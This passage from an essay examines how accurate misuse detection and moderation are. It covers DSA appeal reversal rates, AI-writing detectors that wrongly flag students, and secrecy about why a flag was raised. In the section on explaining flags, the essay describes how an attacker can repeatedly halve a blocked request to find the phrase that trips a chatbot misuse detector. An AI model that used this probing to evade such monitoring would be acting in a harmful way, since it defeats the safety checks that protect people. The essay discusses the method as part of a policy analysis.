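Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to an error rate. It is tempting to read it that way, and to infer that 39% of all the platforms' decisions were wrong. But people who complain aren't a random sample of the people a company has restricted. Two invented companies can have the same reversal rate and very different detectors:

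| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts suspended | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrongly suspended users who appeal and win | 500 | 500 |
| Rightly suspended users who appeal and lose | 500 | 500 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate | 10% | 90% |

An outsider who sees only 1,000 appeals and 500 reversals can't tell which company they are looking at. Even if every appeal is decided correctly, the share of suspensions that were wrong could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The lower limit assumes that everyone who didn't appeal deserved the suspension, and the upper limit assumes that none of them did.

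The company can narrow this range by checking some of the people who didn't appeal. Suppose it reviews a random 300 of the 9,000 silent users and finds that 30 were suspended by mistake. That suggests about 900 wrongful suspensions among silent users, on top of the 500 it has already reversed, for an error rate of roughly 14%. The DSA similarly requires companies' yearly reports to include indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often they may be wrong. In its report for 2024, OpenAI responded partly by saying that a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test, but that figure doesn't show how many flags were false.

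Appeals can also go wrong. The father whom Google reported to the police gave a true explanation in his appeal and lost, so any table of reversals would count his case as a correct decision. A company may also reverse a decision that was reasonable at the time, either because the user has since sent a contract or because the company wants to be generous to a paying customer.

A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, because YouTube may be receiving many hopeless complaints or rejecting good ones. In the same half-year it suspended about 1.5 million users for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of all such suspensions in Maynard's figures. Companies need some defence against people who appeal everything, and OpenAI also warns that misuse of its complaints process may lead to action. But an innocent user who isn't sure what they did wrong may be deterred by such a warning, and their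 valid appeal would then be missing from the statistics.

### When students have to prove they wrote their essays

Universities have tested the demand for proof on a large scale. Since 2023, many have run students' essays through software that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote them. The software relies mostly on features that human writing can share, such as predictable wording, so it can also flag essays that students wrote themselves.

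Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many of them measured how easily a language model could predict each next word, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictable sentences. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%.

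That result comes from testing early-2023 detectors on a small set of short essays, and later tests have found better results. Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) built detectors using a large sample of essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native speakers, though the detectors were trained on the same kind of essay they were tested on. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) audited commercial products and found that one of them, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages, while an older open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. Some detectors now work well in tests, but students usually have no say in which product their university buys, and a detector that is accurate on average may be less accurate for an unusual writer.

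Universities also differ from misuse monitoring in that many students use AI, while misuse is rare, and this makes a university's flags stronger evidence. Suppose 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a detector catches 80% of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises 160 true flags and 8 false ones, so 95% of its flags are correct. At the 61% rate that Liang and colleagues measured, it would raise 488 false flags, and only 25% of its flags would be correct. Even with the 1% rate, a university that checked 100,000 essays with the same share of AI-written work would wrongly flag 800 of them, and the students' tutors would have good reason to think the software was right.

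Such a student has to prove that AI did not write the essay. The tester in case B can produce a contract, but no document certifies that an essay is the student's own work. The nearest thing is a record of the writing. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, got a zero after Turnitin, the detector that many universities use, flagged her assignment. She got her grade back only after sending her department a 15-page file of time-stamped screenshots and notes. She succeeded because her word processor had saved her drafts, which a student who wrote by hand and then typed up a clean copy could not have shown.

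The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 suspected cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university required some accused students to hand over handwritten notes and their internet search histories. It took six months to clear one nursing student and withheld her results while she was applying for jobs. The university called the case figures substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

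That quarter is a better guide to error than a reversal rate because it is a share of everyone the university accused, not only those who contested the accusation. It may still be too low if some innocent students had no drafts to show. A demand for proof such as search histories can also be intrusive, since a student who refuses to hand them over looks guilty.

Adelphi University found that a student, Orion Newby, had used AI for an essay that Turnitin flagged. He denied it and sued. Early in 2026, a New York judge held that the finding had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear his record. Courts in cases like this ask whether the university had a rational ground for its decision, so the ruling doesn't mean every accusation based on a detector is unlawful. Newby also had to sue to get his record cleared, which most students could not afford to do over one essay.

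Official guidance has moved in the same direction. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, says in its framework for disciplinary cases that the university must prove misconduct and students shouldn't have to disprove it. Australia's university regulator, TEQSA, warned in 2025 that detecting AI use in students' work is nearly impossible and urged universities to change how they assess students. Turnitin itself tells customers not to use its AI score as the only basis for acting against a student.

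A tutor can appear to follow this advice without really doing so. After seeing a high score, they may notice stiff phrasing and an odd reference and cite these as further evidence, although neither would have seemed suspicious without the score. Talking to the student about the essay is a better check. Someone who wrote it can usually explain why they chose an argument, though a nervous student may struggle to, and a cheat may have prepared answers. The conversation at least adds evidence that the detector didn't use.

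### Errors that nobody can appeal

Many people whose conversations a detector flags never find out, unlike students whom a university accuses. Article 17 requires a statement of reasons only for the measures it lists, which don't include having staff read a conversation, storing it for longer or reporting it to the police. A company that gives every suspended user a full explanation and a fair hearing could therefore have excellent appeal figures even while its employees read thousands of innocent conversations that no one ever complained about.

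Notice doesn't help much after the harm has happened, as when an employee has read a private conversation. The DSA also lets a company send its reasons at the moment it imposes the restriction, so the user can't object until the service has stopped. Discord's wrongful bans took effect before its staff had finished reviewing the pictures.

Delay can then make a successful appeal useless. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision. The tester in case B has two weeks left on the contract, so at that pace a decision would come more than a month after the job ended. For short jobs, almost all of the protection has to come from the steps the company takes before acting.

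### Should a company explain what set off the flag?

Companies have a serious reason to keep some of this secret. If an attacker learns from a notice that a certain phrase triggered the detector, the attacker can change the phrase and try again. A notice can also warn a suspect about an investigation, which is partly why US banks are not allowed to tell customers that the bank has reported them for suspected money laundering.

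This argument is weaker for a block that the user can see. Suppose a request contains eight phrases and one triggers the detector. An attacker who gets no explanation can send half of the phrases, see whether the block returns, and keep halving, which finds the phrase in three tests. Secrecy delays this attacker by a few minutes, unless the company notices the testing and closes the account. An honest user is much less likely to run such tests and will remain confused.

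Secrecy protects a detector more when users aren't told about a flag. An attacker who doesn't know about the flag has no result to learn from, so the halving method fails. The security argument is therefore strongest for the hidden steps, which innocent users can't challenge.

A company can avoid much of the conflict by explaining its concern without explaining how the detector works. In case B, it could say that it has withheld code for breaking into a server and needs evidence of the owner's permission. The tester would then know what to send, and an attacker would learn nothing new, because they already know what they asked for. In case A, "we flagged encoded text" would be enough. The DSA seems to allow this kind of notice. The reasons must be as specific as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and must let the user make effective use of an appeal, but the law doesn't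 list thresholds or a detector's inner workings among the things a company has to reveal.

Some detectors flag a subtler sign, such as a sequence of ordinary requests that matches the habits of a known criminal group. Telling a flagged user what the sequence was would help the group change its habits, but a vague notice about "suspicious activity" would give an innocent user nothing specific to respond to. The company could show the full evidence to an independent reviewer, who keeps it secret and tests the user's explanation against it. This is worse for the user than seeing the evidence, because the reviewer may not know which innocent explanation to ask about.

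If early notice would endanger someone, the company can delay it. Once an investigation has closed without finding harm, there is usually much less reason to hide that an employee read the conversation. Even a letter three months later lets the user complain, ask for stored scores to be deleted, or take private matters elsewhere. But thousands of such letters would alarm people who had done nothing wrong, and might discourage more of them from confiding in a chatbot than the secret reading did. Someone who believes that privacy is a right will probably think users are entitled to know anyway. If a company decides against late notice because of the alarm it would cause, users can't report errors they don't know about, so the company would need people outside the review team to recheck a random sample of the conversations its staff have read.
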